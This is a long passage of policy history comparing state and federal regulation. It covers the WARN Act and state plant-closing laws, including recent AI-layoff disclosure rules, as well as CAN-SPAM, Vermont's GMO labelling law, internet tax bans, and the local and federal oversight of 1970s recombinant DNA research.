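Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act in 1988, when only three states had binding laws on plant closings. Unlike the carmakers, employers never asked Congress for a federal law. The act requires larger employers to give workers sixty days' warning before they close a plant or lay off a large part of its workforce. States may require more, and several have since done so. Some now also ask employers whether automation or artificial intelligence caused the layoffs.

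### Why notice became an issue

In the 1970s many factories in the older industrial states closed as companies moved production elsewhere in the country or abroad. Workers often learned of a closing only days ahead. Reliable national figures came later, from a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. *Plant Closing* (1986), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, reports that blue-collar workers in the survey got seven days' notice on average and white-collar workers two weeks. Blue-collar workers got two weeks' notice at unionised workplaces and two days elsewhere.

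Two weeks is too short to organise much help. The study estimated that a full program of retraining, counselling and job search takes two to four months to prepare, and found that workers were much more likely to take part if it began before they lost their jobs. Notice seldom saved a plant, because a few months were rarely enough to turn a failing business around.

Employers feared that customers, lenders and key staff would abandon a plant once they knew it was closing. The study's interviews with three American forest-products companies, all with Canadian subsidiaries, give some idea of how justified this fear was. One company gave no notice in about 80% of its American closings. Another recommended ninety days' notice and had no trouble with credit, customers or morale. The Canadian subsidiaries seemed to have little trouble with laws that required notice, yet all three companies opposed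 such a law in the United States. Three companies are a small sample, but their experience suggests that their objection was not only practical, and one spokesman called it philosophical.

### The first state laws

Maine passed the first extensive plant-closing law in 1971. It covered workplaces that had employed 100 or more people in the previous year. An employer had to tell the state's labor bureau sixty days before closing or relocating such a workplace, and also had to tell the workers and the town if it was moving out of Maine. The only fine, $500, applied only to moves out of the state.

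Maine's severance rule cost employers more. At first an employer owed severance only if it had failed to give notice. From 1973 it owed workers with at least three years in the job a week's pay for each year of service, whether or not it had given notice. By the end of 1985, companies had paid about $4.6 million to 3,580 workers, or nearly $1,300 each.

Wisconsin followed in 1976, shortly after a company shut down without notice, left the state and failed to pay its workers' final wages. Its law required firms with at least 100 employees in the state to give sixty days' notice of a closing, merger or move that would end operations affecting ten or more people. The fine was at most $50 for each worker affected. Until 1984, employers had to notify only a state agency, not the workers.

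Many employers in both states did not comply with the law. *Plant Closings and Their Regulation in Maine, 1971–1982* (Folbre, Leighton and Roderick 1984) documented poor compliance in Maine. The Office of Technology Assessment found that only thirteen of the twenty-three closings covered by Maine's severance rule between 1982 and 1985 came with the full sixty days' notice. Wisconsin's estimated compliance rate from 1976 to 1983 was between 25% and 33%.

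Other states mostly tried persuasion. Michigan adopted a voluntary notice law in 1979, and an official who had followed it from the start could recall only one firm that had formally notified the labor department. In 1984 Massachusetts required a good-faith effort to give notice, but only from firms that took certain kinds of state financing. Maryland passed a law in 1985 calling for ninety days' notice where possible, then mailed voluntary guidelines to 95,000 employers. Connecticut required no notice but made employers keep paying for health insurance after some closings.

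Philadelphia's city council went further than any of these states. In 1982 it passed an ordinance, over the mayor's disapproval, that let courts delay a closing until the employer had given sixty days' notice. If the plant had already shut, courts could award each worker up to sixty days' wages.

Lindquist (1989), in *Maine's Plant-Closing Law*, counted eight other states that passed plant-closing laws, some voluntary and some compulsory, between Maine's act and the federal one. By early 1988, only Maine, Wisconsin and Hawaii required advance notice.

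### Fifteen years of federal bills

Members of Congress introduced bills on advance notice in every Congress from 1973 on, when Maine was the only state with such a law. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress recommended that firms moving production abroad give sixty days' notice to their workers and to two federal departments. Labor Department officials later said they knew of no firm that had notified the department.

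No bill requiring notice reached a vote in either chamber of Congress until November 1985. That year's House bill originally required employers to consult unions about alternatives to a closing, and let courts extend the notice period and reinstate workers. House members removed these provisions on the floor and narrowed the bill's coverage, but it still lost, 208 to 203.

Supporters tried again in 1987 with a stricter Senate proposal. It would have required firms with 50 or more employees to give 90 days' notice, and those with more than 500 to give 180, according to *Plant Closing Laws* (1987), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed it. The proposal's sponsors planned to attach it to a major trade bill. Opponents circulated a private study which estimated that notice laws would have cost the country 460,000 jobs between 1982 and 1986. GAO's *Evaluation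 of Cost Estimate of Proposed Advance Notice Requirement* found that the study's method did not support this figure, because it compared job growth across countries without allowing for their different tax, budget and monetary policies.

The trade bill that Congress passed in 1988 kept a shorter notice requirement, and President Reagan vetoed the bill in May, objecting to that requirement. Congress then passed the requirement as a separate bill in July. Reagan still disliked it, but he "bowed to election year political pressure," as Ehrenberg and Jakubson write in *Why WARN?*, and let it become law without his signature on August 4. It took effect six months later.

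### What the act requires

The *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (1988) applies to businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time staff, or with at least 100 employees who together work 4,000 hours a week or more, not counting overtime. Such an employer must give sixty days' written notice to the workers or their union, to the state and to the local government. The duty arises in two situations:

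- A *plant closing* is the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, that costs at least fifty full-time workers their jobs within thirty days.
- A *mass layoff* is any other cut at one site within thirty days that affects at least 500 full-time workers, or at least fifty if they make up a third of the full-time workforce there.

An employer may give less notice if the job losses result from a natural disaster or some other event that it could not reasonably have foreseen. It may also give less notice of a closing if it was seeking money or business that could have kept the plant open and believed in good faith that a warning would have ruined its chances. In each case it must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice was short. The act does not cover the end of a temporary project whose workers knew it was temporary, or a closing that is part of a strike or lockout.

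No federal agency enforces the notice requirement, so workers, unions and local governments must sue in federal court. The court cannot stop the closing, but it can award each worker back pay and benefits for every day of missing notice, up to sixty days or half the number of days the person had worked there, whichever is less. An employer that fails to notify the local government can also owe up to $500 a day, unless it pays its workers what it owes them within three weeks.

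The act's savings clause makes these rights "in addition to, and not in lieu of" any that workers have under contracts or other statutes. The notice periods run at the same time, so an employer that owes sixty days' notice under both state and federal law gives sixty days in total.

| Rule | Employers covered | Job losses covered | Notice | Most an employer could owe for giving none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
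| Maine, 1971 | 100 or more people at the site | Closing or relocation | 60 days | $500 in all, for moves out of state |
| Wisconsin, 1976 | 100 or more in the state | End of operations affecting 10 or more | 60 days | $50 per worker |
| Philadelphia, 1982 | 50 or more at the site | Closing or distant relocation | 60 days | 60 days' wages per worker |
| House bill, 1985 (rejected) | 50 or more full-time at one site | 100 jobs, or 50 if at least 30% of the workforce | 90 days | 90 days' back pay per worker |
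| WARN, 1988 | 100 or more | Closing: 50 jobs. Layoff: 500, or 50 if at least a third of the site | 60 days | 60 days' back pay per worker, plus $500 a day |

Unlike Maine's law, the federal act required no severance pay, and it left out the small closings that Wisconsin covered. But it made companies owe much more for failing to give notice. A company that closed a plant without notice and dismissed 200 long-serving workers, each earning $80 a day, would have owed a fine of at most $500 in Maine and $10,000 in Wisconsin. Under the federal act, it would owe nearly $700,000 in back pay, even if only the roughly 43 working days in the notice period counted.

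### State laws or national politics?

Defensive preemption explains little of this. Business representatives, including some whose own companies gave generous notice, all opposed a federal requirement. They had little reason to want one, because the state laws were few, their fines were small, and Maine and Wisconsin both required sixty days' notice and set the threshold at 100 employees.

Differing state laws would also have been less of a problem for these employers than for carmakers, because a notice law applies to a workplace, not to a product sold nationwide. A company with plants in Maine and Ohio could follow Maine's rule in Maine and ignore it in Ohio. Because the federal act set only a minimum, employers still had to follow stricter state laws.

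The desire for a federal floor fits this case better. The Office of Technology Assessment counted bills in at least twenty states, but very few states passed a binding law. State officials may have feared that a notice requirement would drive employers to other states, which would also explain why Massachusetts, Maryland and Michigan settled for voluntary rules. If so, a union that wanted notice everywhere had good reason to go to Congress. This is an inference from which bills became law, and the others may have failed simply because employers lobbied state legislators effectively.

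National politics seems to have mattered most. The campaign in Congress began when one state had a law. By the time two did, it was within three votes of changing the result in the House. Labor representatives were as united in favour of the requirement as business was against it. The main change between 1985 and 1988 was in the political setting. Sponsors could attach the requirement to a large trade bill, and after the veto, the approaching election made a second veto politically risky.

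It is harder to say whether Congress learned from the states. The act's sixty days' notice and 100-employee threshold match Maine's and Wisconsin's, but sponsors had started from ninety days or more and a threshold of fifty, so bargaining alone may explain the match. The back-pay remedy resembles Philadelphia's. Congress also avoided the small fines that had not worked in Maine and Wisconsin, but the House bill already relied on back pay before the Office of Technology Assessment reported on compliance in the two states.

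### Did workers get more notice?

The first federal review, GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), found that about half the employers surveyed had given no notice, and many of the rest had given less than the act required. Even so, notice had probably become more common. About 30% of employers in GAO's study gave sixty days' notice, compared with 11% to 18% in a 1987 study, according to the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. These two surveys cannot show that the law caused the difference.

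Researchers have struggled to measure the WARN Act's effect because it began everywhere at once, leaving no part of the country for comparison. Some early studies concluded that the act had done little to increase long written notice. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and WARN Act* (2024) found that notice rose sharply a couple of years after the act took effect. The rise was similar in timing and size across the country, which suggests a federal cause, since state laws would have raised notice mainly in the states that had them. The delay leaves some doubt, because a recession that began in mid-1990 also affected most of the country and may have changed which firms were closing plants.

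There is stronger evidence that the act's coverage is narrow. GAO found that in 1990 the act exempted 64% of layoffs that affected fifty or more people at firms with at least 100 workers. Even among 115 layoffs of 250 or more people, it exempted about a quarter because they affected less than a third of the workforce. The bill that the House rejected in 1985 would have covered any loss of 100 jobs at a site, regardless of the share of the workforce affected.

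The one-third rule also means that the act works quite differently for closings and layoffs. GAO's figures for 2001 show the contrast:

| Events in 2001 | Total | Covered by WARN | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant closures | 1,253 | 1,026 | 82% |
| Mass layoffs | 7,097 | 948 | 13% |
| Both | 8,350 | 1,974 | 24% |

The act, written with factory closings in mind, thus covers most of them but few of the job cuts that companies make while staying open. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions* reports that Ehrenberg and Jakubson were more positive than GAO about compliance but agreed with it about coverage. It adds that the act's terms have barely changed since 1988.

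More notice may not help workers find jobs sooner. Early studies, which used surveys of displaced workers from 1984 and 1986, found that notice had mixed or modest effects on unemployment. The surveys predate the act, and much of the notice they covered was voluntary. Employers who gave notice may therefore have differed from others in ways that also affected their workers' job prospects.

### States go beyond the federal minimum

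More states passed notice laws after Congress acted than before. *Mini-WARN Acts*, a survey by the law firm K&L Gates, lists sixteen states that had such laws just before New York joined them. Compliance was voluntary in Michigan and Minnesota, and some of the other states required very little.

Most of the stronger state laws cover smaller employers. California and Illinois cover those with seventy-five or more workers, according to *State WARN Acts*. In 2008, New York became the first state to require ninety days' notice, and Maine and New Jersey later did the same. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, New York's law covers firms with at least fifty full-time employees and applies when a firm lays off 250 of them in total, or twenty-five if they make up a third of the workforce at a site. None of these laws needed a federal waiver.

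In March 2025 New York also began using its notices to collect information about automation. An employer that files one must now say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology. By early 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

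Perhaps few employers replaced workers with AI in that first year, but the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gives reasons to distrust the answers. The state added the question to its form without amending the statute, so employers may think it is optional. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box when automation was only one of several causes. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned before the question appeared that companies might be reluctant to admit AI's role.

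Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, found that employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figures cover a different period and the whole country, but they make it hard to accept New York's zero as a measure of AI's effect on jobs there.

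Other states have put the question into law. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026. Governor Ned Lamont said that states could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C., to do the right thing". On September 30, California's governor signed a bill that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure, and requires the state to publish quarterly totals of jobs lost to technology. The law takes effect in July 2027. It does not change the state's coverage thresholds, sixty-day notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

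New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than fifty employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). These reports would not depend on layoff notices, so they would capture gradual reductions that never trigger one. The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in early September 2026.

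In 2025, US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026, and Giella described both bills as still pending in early December. Congress's first step on plant closings was also to require data. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 required the Labor Department to publish yearly figures on closings, but by September 1986 the department had not issued any reports.

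## Spam, genetically modified food and internet taxes

The WARN Act left states free to demand more than Congress did, but in three other fields Congress quickly restricted what states could do. In 2003 it overrode California's law on commercial email before that law took effect. In 2016 it overrode Vermont's rule on labelling genetically modified food 28 days after companies had to start complying. In 1998 it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, at first for three years and eventually permanently.

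### Six years of state spam laws

Nevada passed the first state law on spam, or unsolicited commercial email, in July 1997. The Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 13* (1997) made anyone who emailed an advertisement liable to the recipient for at least $10 a message plus legal fees, unless the sender already had a relationship with the recipient or had the recipient's consent. Senders could also email strangers without liability if the message was recognisable as an advertisement, identified the sender and explained how to refuse more.

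Most states that followed took a similar approach. Thirty-six states had spam laws by the start of 2004, according to Ford's *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), though other counts range from thirty-five to thirty-eight. Ford sorted the provisions by type and worked out which ones the 2003 federal act displaced.

| What the state law did | States | Fate under the federal act, in Ford's reading |
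|---|---|---|
| Banned false subject lines, routing information or return addresses | 32 | Survived |
| Required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line | 22 | Displaced |
| Made senders offer and honour an opt-out | 21 | Displaced by a federal opt-out rule, weaker than some |
| Required the sender's contact details | 15 | Displaced by a federal rule requiring a postal address |
| Banned the sale of software that forges routing information | 15 | Survived |
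| Banned breaches of an internet provider's own policies | 9 | Survived |
| Required the recipient's consent first (opt-in) | 2 | Displaced |

These laws did little to reduce spam. *State Laws Fail to Suppress Spam* (Pew Charitable Trusts, July 2003) attributed this to weak enforcement, confusion about jurisdiction and expensive lawsuits. Delaware had the strictest law, the only opt-in rule then in force, but had not successfully prosecuted anyone under it. Washington had done best, with four successful cases.

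Honest marketers had settled on one set of practices that satisfied nearly all the state spam laws, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). They gave real contact details, honoured opt-outs, avoided deceptive subject lines and added labels in the few states that required them. Complying with thirty-five overlapping laws therefore cost them far less than complying with thirty-five different ones would have, as in the earlier example of nearly identical rules.

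Even so, the industry had started to look to Congress before California acted. The Direct Marketing Association had argued for years that its members could regulate themselves. But in October 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Spam* (Smith, 2006), it said it would seek legislation because fraudulent email was damaging the medium for everyone. By July 2003 several federal bills already contained strong preemption clauses, according to Matthew Prince, who ran an anti-spam company and opposed those clauses.

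### California's opt-in law

In September 2003 California passed a law that prohibited the marketers' common practices. It banned advertising email to anyone who had not agreed to receive it, except existing customers, who could still opt out. The penalty was $1,000 per email, up to $1 million per incident, according to Consumer Reports. The state's attorney general, email providers and individual recipients could all sue. A mailing to 1,000 Californians could cost a company $1 million. If the same mailing had broken Nevada's law, the sender would have owed $10,000 plus legal fees, or more if recipients could prove greater losses.

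An opt-out rule lets companies email people until they refuse, while an opt-in rule requires their consent first. If 500 companies obtain a person's address, that person may have to refuse 500 times under an opt-out rule. Opt-in saves recipients time, but marketers lose customers who would have bought something and never thought to sign up. Smith cites a 2004 survey in which 5% of email users said they had ordered something because of an unsolicited message.

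Companies also could not easily apply California's rules only to Californians, since an email address doesn't show where its owner lives. A company with a national mailing list might have had to get consent from everyone on it. In the federal act's findings, Congress cited the same problem and concluded that law-abiding businesses struggled to know which state's rules applied to them.

California's law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. Marketers lobbied Congress for a less restrictive law to displace it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). The Senate passed its first version in October by 97 votes to 0, and the House passed an amended one in November by 392 to 5. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and it took effect the day California's law would have.

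The act lets companies send commercial email to people who never asked for it. Senders must use honest subject lines and routing information, identify the message as an advertisement, give a postal address, and stop within ten business days if the recipient opts out. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue violators, but individual recipients can't. Damages for many violations can reach $250 per email, with a cap of $2 million, and a court can triple them in aggravated cases.

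Marketers and internet providers both praised the federal act, although spam cost the providers money and some marketers profited from it. Debra Bowen, a California state senator who had written one of the state's earlier spam laws, said the act "doesn't can spam. It legalizes it." She was right about California and Delaware, but more than half the states had no opt-out requirement before 2004, so the act gave their residents a right to opt out that state law had not given them.

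### What the states kept

The CAN-SPAM Act displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception". It also preserves state laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law, and laws on fraud and computer crime. Thirty-two states had banned some kind of false information in spam, so most states kept at least part of their spam law.

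Ford argued in 2005 that states could also keep their own ways of enforcing these surviving rules, including lawsuits by recipients, and California's experience supports this. According to *Beyond CANSPAM* (2025), a paper by the marketing-compliance vendor PossibleNOW, recipients can still sue for $1,000 per email under the section of California's 2003 law that covers misleading headers and subject lines, and courts there have held that federal law does not displace that section. Congress therefore removed the requirement that the industry most disliked but left some threat of private lawsuits.

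### Did spam fall?

Spam grew at first. According to figures Smith cites from Postini, an email security company, it rose from about half of all email in early 2003 to about three-quarters when the act passed, and to between 75% and 80% by the end of 2004.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) was more positive. The commission reported that spam volume had begun to level off and that less spam reached people's inboxes, but it credited better filters for the drop in inbox spam. Its staff also checked 100 leading online retailers. All offered an opt-out, and 89 honoured it.

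But retailers with a reputation to protect were never the main problem. MX Logic, a filtering company, found that 97% of unsolicited commercial email in 2004 broke the CAN-SPAM Act's rules. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reports that compliance stayed below 1% throughout 2006.

*CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) is the most careful test of the act's effect. Kigerl analysed about 2.07 million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to addresses that an archive had set up as bait. He compared monthly totals before and after the act and found no observable effect on the amount of spam, or on the number of messages that appeared to come from the United States. Compliance with one of the three requirements studied fell after the act passed. These results are compatible with the commission's finding that inboxes had improved, because bait addresses collect spam before any provider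 can filter it.

Enforcement may have mattered more than the rules. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) used a larger sample that ran to 2013 and found that months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam. It found no such pattern for fines. These are correlations, and prosecutions may have increased at the same time as technical defences improved.

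California's law might not have worked any better. Spammers who hid their identities and worked from abroad could have ignored an opt-in rule as easily as an opt-out one. Delaware's opt-in law had achieved little, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it, whereas California's would have let any recipient sue. Kigerl later recommended adding both an opt-in rule and consumer lawsuits to the federal act. Congress intervened before California could become the first state to try the two together.

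### Vermont's food labels

Vermont's Act 120, passed in 2014, required labels on packaged food if genetically engineered material made up more than 0.9% of its weight, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Advertising and Marketing Law Alert*. It also barred manufacturers from calling such food "natural". Food companies had until July 1, 2016, to comply. They sued, and Covington's *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go into Effect* (2015) reports that in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law but let some of their free-speech claims continue.

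The National Law Review's *“GMO” Labeling Food Fight* explains that although Vermont is a tiny market, manufacturers had to either make separate packages for it or change their labels nationwide. Proposals pending in other states might soon have made that choice harder, and so might the laws that Connecticut passed in 2013 and Maine in 2014, which had not yet taken effect because too few other states had passed similar ones.

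Laws with this kind of trigger spare a state the risk of acting alone, so legislators can support a rule without exposing local firms to costs that competitors elsewhere avoid. These laws also make regulation harder for companies to predict, because one more state's decision can bring several laws into force at once.

The evidence behind Vermont's rule was weak. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified foods posed no additional risk, as Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Supporters answered that people had a right to know how their food was made, whether or not it was dangerous. Testifying for Vermont before a House committee, Daloz (2015) added that the whole country had often adopted policies developed by states, once those policies had been "given time to mature".

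Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food lasted about four weeks. An earlier Senate bill to replace state laws with a voluntary standard had failed, according to *Will Vermont's GMO-Labeling Law Remain?*, a blog post by the supplement maker Garden of Life. On July 7, 2016, the Senate approved a mandatory national standard by 63 votes to 30, as Morgan Lewis' *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law* (2016) reports. President Obama signed it on July 29, and Vermont stopped enforcing its own law on August 2, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020).

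The federal standard required much less of companies. They could print a digital code that shoppers had to scan, and small companies could give a phone number or web address instead. Congress let the Department of Agriculture decide how much modified material would trigger disclosure, and gave it two years to write the rules. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own labelling rules, even though no federal rules were in place yet.

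The federal law did not mention Vermont's ban on the word "natural", so lawyers were unsure whether that part of Act 120 remained in force, according to JD Supra's *New Federal Law Will Require Disclosure*.

### A better bargain for the states in 1990

Food companies had conceded more to get national labels in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, when they had to accept strict federal rules that states could enforce.

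The 2016 law was weaker because supporters of labels on modified food had a weaker case than supporters of nutrition labels, not because of the number of states involved. Manufacturers in both periods faced the prospect of many different state rules, but that prospect only sets an upper limit on what companies will concede. Within that limit, the outcome depends on how hard the other side can push. Few people doubted that fat or salt content could matter to health, whereas supporters of labels on modified food had to argue for disclosure against the advice of most experts. They still got a mandatory standard after the voluntary bill failed, which suggests that the companies needed some of their votes.

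### A three-year ban on internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from taxing the monthly fees customers pay for internet access. It also barred taxes that treated online sales worse than the same sales in a shop, and barred more than one state from taxing the same online sale unless the second state gave credit for tax paid to the first. The ban was due to end after three years. A grandfather clause let states that already taxed access continue.

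Congress extended the ban eight times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, and then made it permanent:

| Year of the law | New end date of the ban | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 1, 2001 | Thirteen states keep existing taxes |
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Ban covers broadband over phone lines but not internet calls |
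| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | States that had repealed their taxes lose the exemption |
| 2014 (two laws) | December 11, 2014, then October 1, 2015 | None |
| 2015 (three laws) | December 11, 2015, then December 22, then October 1, 2016 | None |
| 2016 | None | Exemption for existing taxes ends on June 30, 2020 |

Congress debated the ban at length before extending it in 2007. President Bush signed the extension on October 31, the day before the old ban expired (The Tax Adviser, 2015). After that, Congress attached most extensions to government funding bills. It put the permanent ban in a trade bill, which the Senate passed 75 to 20 and President Obama signed on February 24, 2016.

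The states with existing taxes lost their protection gradually. Several of the original thirteen dropped their taxes voluntarily, and the 2007 law barred them from reinstating them. By 2016 seven states still had them, or six by another count. Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin collected a combined total of about $563 million a year, and Congress gave them four more years to replace the money.

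By one estimate, all states and localities together could have raised $6.5 billion a year by taxing internet access. The ban may have helped some people get online, but most customers would have paid for access anyway. Cost accounted for only about 6% of the reasons people gave in 2013 for not using the internet. Some scholars also argue that each new user adds less value for everyone else as the network grows. The case for the ban had thus arguably weakened by the time Congress made it permanent, an example of how a temporary measure can become locked in.

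Unlike the email and food laws, the internet tax law did not replace state rules with federal ones. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) cited it as a model for stopping state AI laws without writing a federal rule, an idea close to the AI moratoria that later came before Congress. The comparison is weaker than it looks because blocking a state tax costs states revenue, while blocking a safety or consumer law may remove protection that nothing else provides.

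### Is one outlier state enough?

In all three cases a deadline pushed Congress to act. California and Vermont had each set a date by which companies had to comply, and Congress set its own deadlines on internet taxes by passing temporary bans. Even so, Congress let the tax ban lapse in November 2003 before renewing it the next year, and it missed Vermont's deadline by four weeks.

The affected companies also wanted broadly the same thing. Email marketers and internet providers backed a single federal law despite their conflicting interests, and food manufacturers opposed labeling rules that differed by state. Internet providers and their customers both gained from untaxed access, while the governments that wanted to tax it lost revenue.

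All three industries sold to a national market, but only email and packaged food were hard to adapt to one state's rules. An internet provider knows where its customers live and can add a local tax to the bill, so differing taxes were less of a problem than differing labeling rules.

California and Vermont suggest that a single strict state can provoke Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal action against such an outlier makes sense only if its rule is also flawed in substance and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In their account, Vermont's law met both conditions, the second because so many other states seemed ready to follow.

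California's email law comes closer to being a case where one state was enough to bring about a federal law. Companies had adapted to more than thirty other state laws, and Congress finished the federal act within about three months of California's decision. But by then the marketers' trade association had been seeking legislation for almost a year, and preemptive bills were already before Congress. California's law probably explains why Congress acted that December, and why marketers cared so much about preemption, better than it explains why Congress passed a federal act at all.

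Delaware is the clearest evidence against the simple version of the claim. It also required consent before commercial email, but marketers kept treating opt-out as good enough. Delaware was small, had won no cases and did not let recipients sue. The earlier sections include similar examples. When only California limited car exhaust, in 1964, carmakers first called it a special case. When only Maine required notice of plant closings, in 1971, employers did not ask Congress for relief. A lone state seems to provoke a quick federal response only when firms expect it to enforce a costly rule and cannot confine the cost to that state, or when they expect other states to follow.

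## Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

In 1977 Congress seemed about to regulate recombinant DNA research, while cities and states were writing their own rules. Scientists asked for a single national standard, as carmakers had in the 1960s, but many then turned against the bills, none of which reached the floor of either chamber. Congress has never passed a general law on the subject.

### The scientists' pause

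Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They then insert it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it and may make a substance it didn't make before, such as insulin. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so scientists worried that an engineered strain might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm over recombinant DNA to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning in 1971. He intended to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after a colleague objected. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One kind would give bacteria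 new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA from bacteria or other viruses.

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to continue the pause for some experiments and to resume most of the others, with stricter precautions for those estimated to be riskier.

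The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and also relied on strains of bacteria and viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the rules at first bound only NIH-funded research, and that other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the work they paid for. Privately funded laboratories were not required to follow them.

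### Local rules

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when a local newspaper ran a cover story about it in June 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought the university, called public hearings. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that these hearings turned a matter of national research policy into one of public health, over which cities had long had broad powers.

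On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. *Current Opinion*, published at the time by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, reported that the moratorium covered only experiments at levels P3 and P4, though later accounts often describe it as a ban on all recombinant DNA work.

The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in February, and even Vellucci voted for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance banned P4 experiments and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The council also required each institution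 to write a safety manual and train its laboratory staff.

Some scientists said that Cambridge's rules put them behind their rivals. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the city prohibited work that NIH allowed. Laboratory workers at Harvard said that, without the restrictions, they could have pursued a discovery that researchers in California made in 1977.

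Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to regulate the research before Cambridge did. Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Princeton in New Jersey and Amherst in Massachusetts also passed ordinances or resolutions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Berkeley required private laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines.

Maryland and New York passed the broadest laws. The Maryland General Assembly complained that many laboratories were under "no compulsion to meet even the most minimal safety standards". From July 1977, Maryland required a licence for recombinant DNA research, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each day of wilful violation. New York's 1978 law required a certificate from the health commissioner, according to a state health department memo (Axelrod, 1979). The state's rules on containment and experiments had to be substantially equivalent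 to NIH's (New York State Senate, *§ 3222. Certification*).

Most of these places extended the NIH guidelines to private laboratories rather than writing their own standards. Researchers who already followed the guidelines so had little new to learn when another city acted, apart from extra requirements like those in Cambridge. They had more reason to worry about what a future council might do.

### The bills of 1977 and 1978

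In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new statute. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that some form of federal legislation would eventually control the work.

Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform rules, after Cambridge and other university towns began writing different ones. In April a geneticist at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy, objecting that the main Senate bill, which Kennedy sponsored, no longer overrode local law, or barely did. The geneticist warned that without a provision overriding local law, every locality would reopen the question of what counted as safe.

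Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created an eleven-member national commission with six seats reserved for people who were not biologists. Kennedy wanted the federal standards to be a floor that local governments could exceed, so researchers would have faced elaborate national controls without protection from stricter local ones.

The main House bill of 1978, H.R. 11192, was simpler. Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the bill, describes it in the memo *The Recombinant DNA Act* as a two-year measure that would have applied NIH's containment and experimental rules to everyone. Federal officials could have inspected laboratories, suspended grants, imposed fines of $5,000 and asked courts to stop unlawful work. A commission would have studied longer-term policy. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, personally endorsed the bill.

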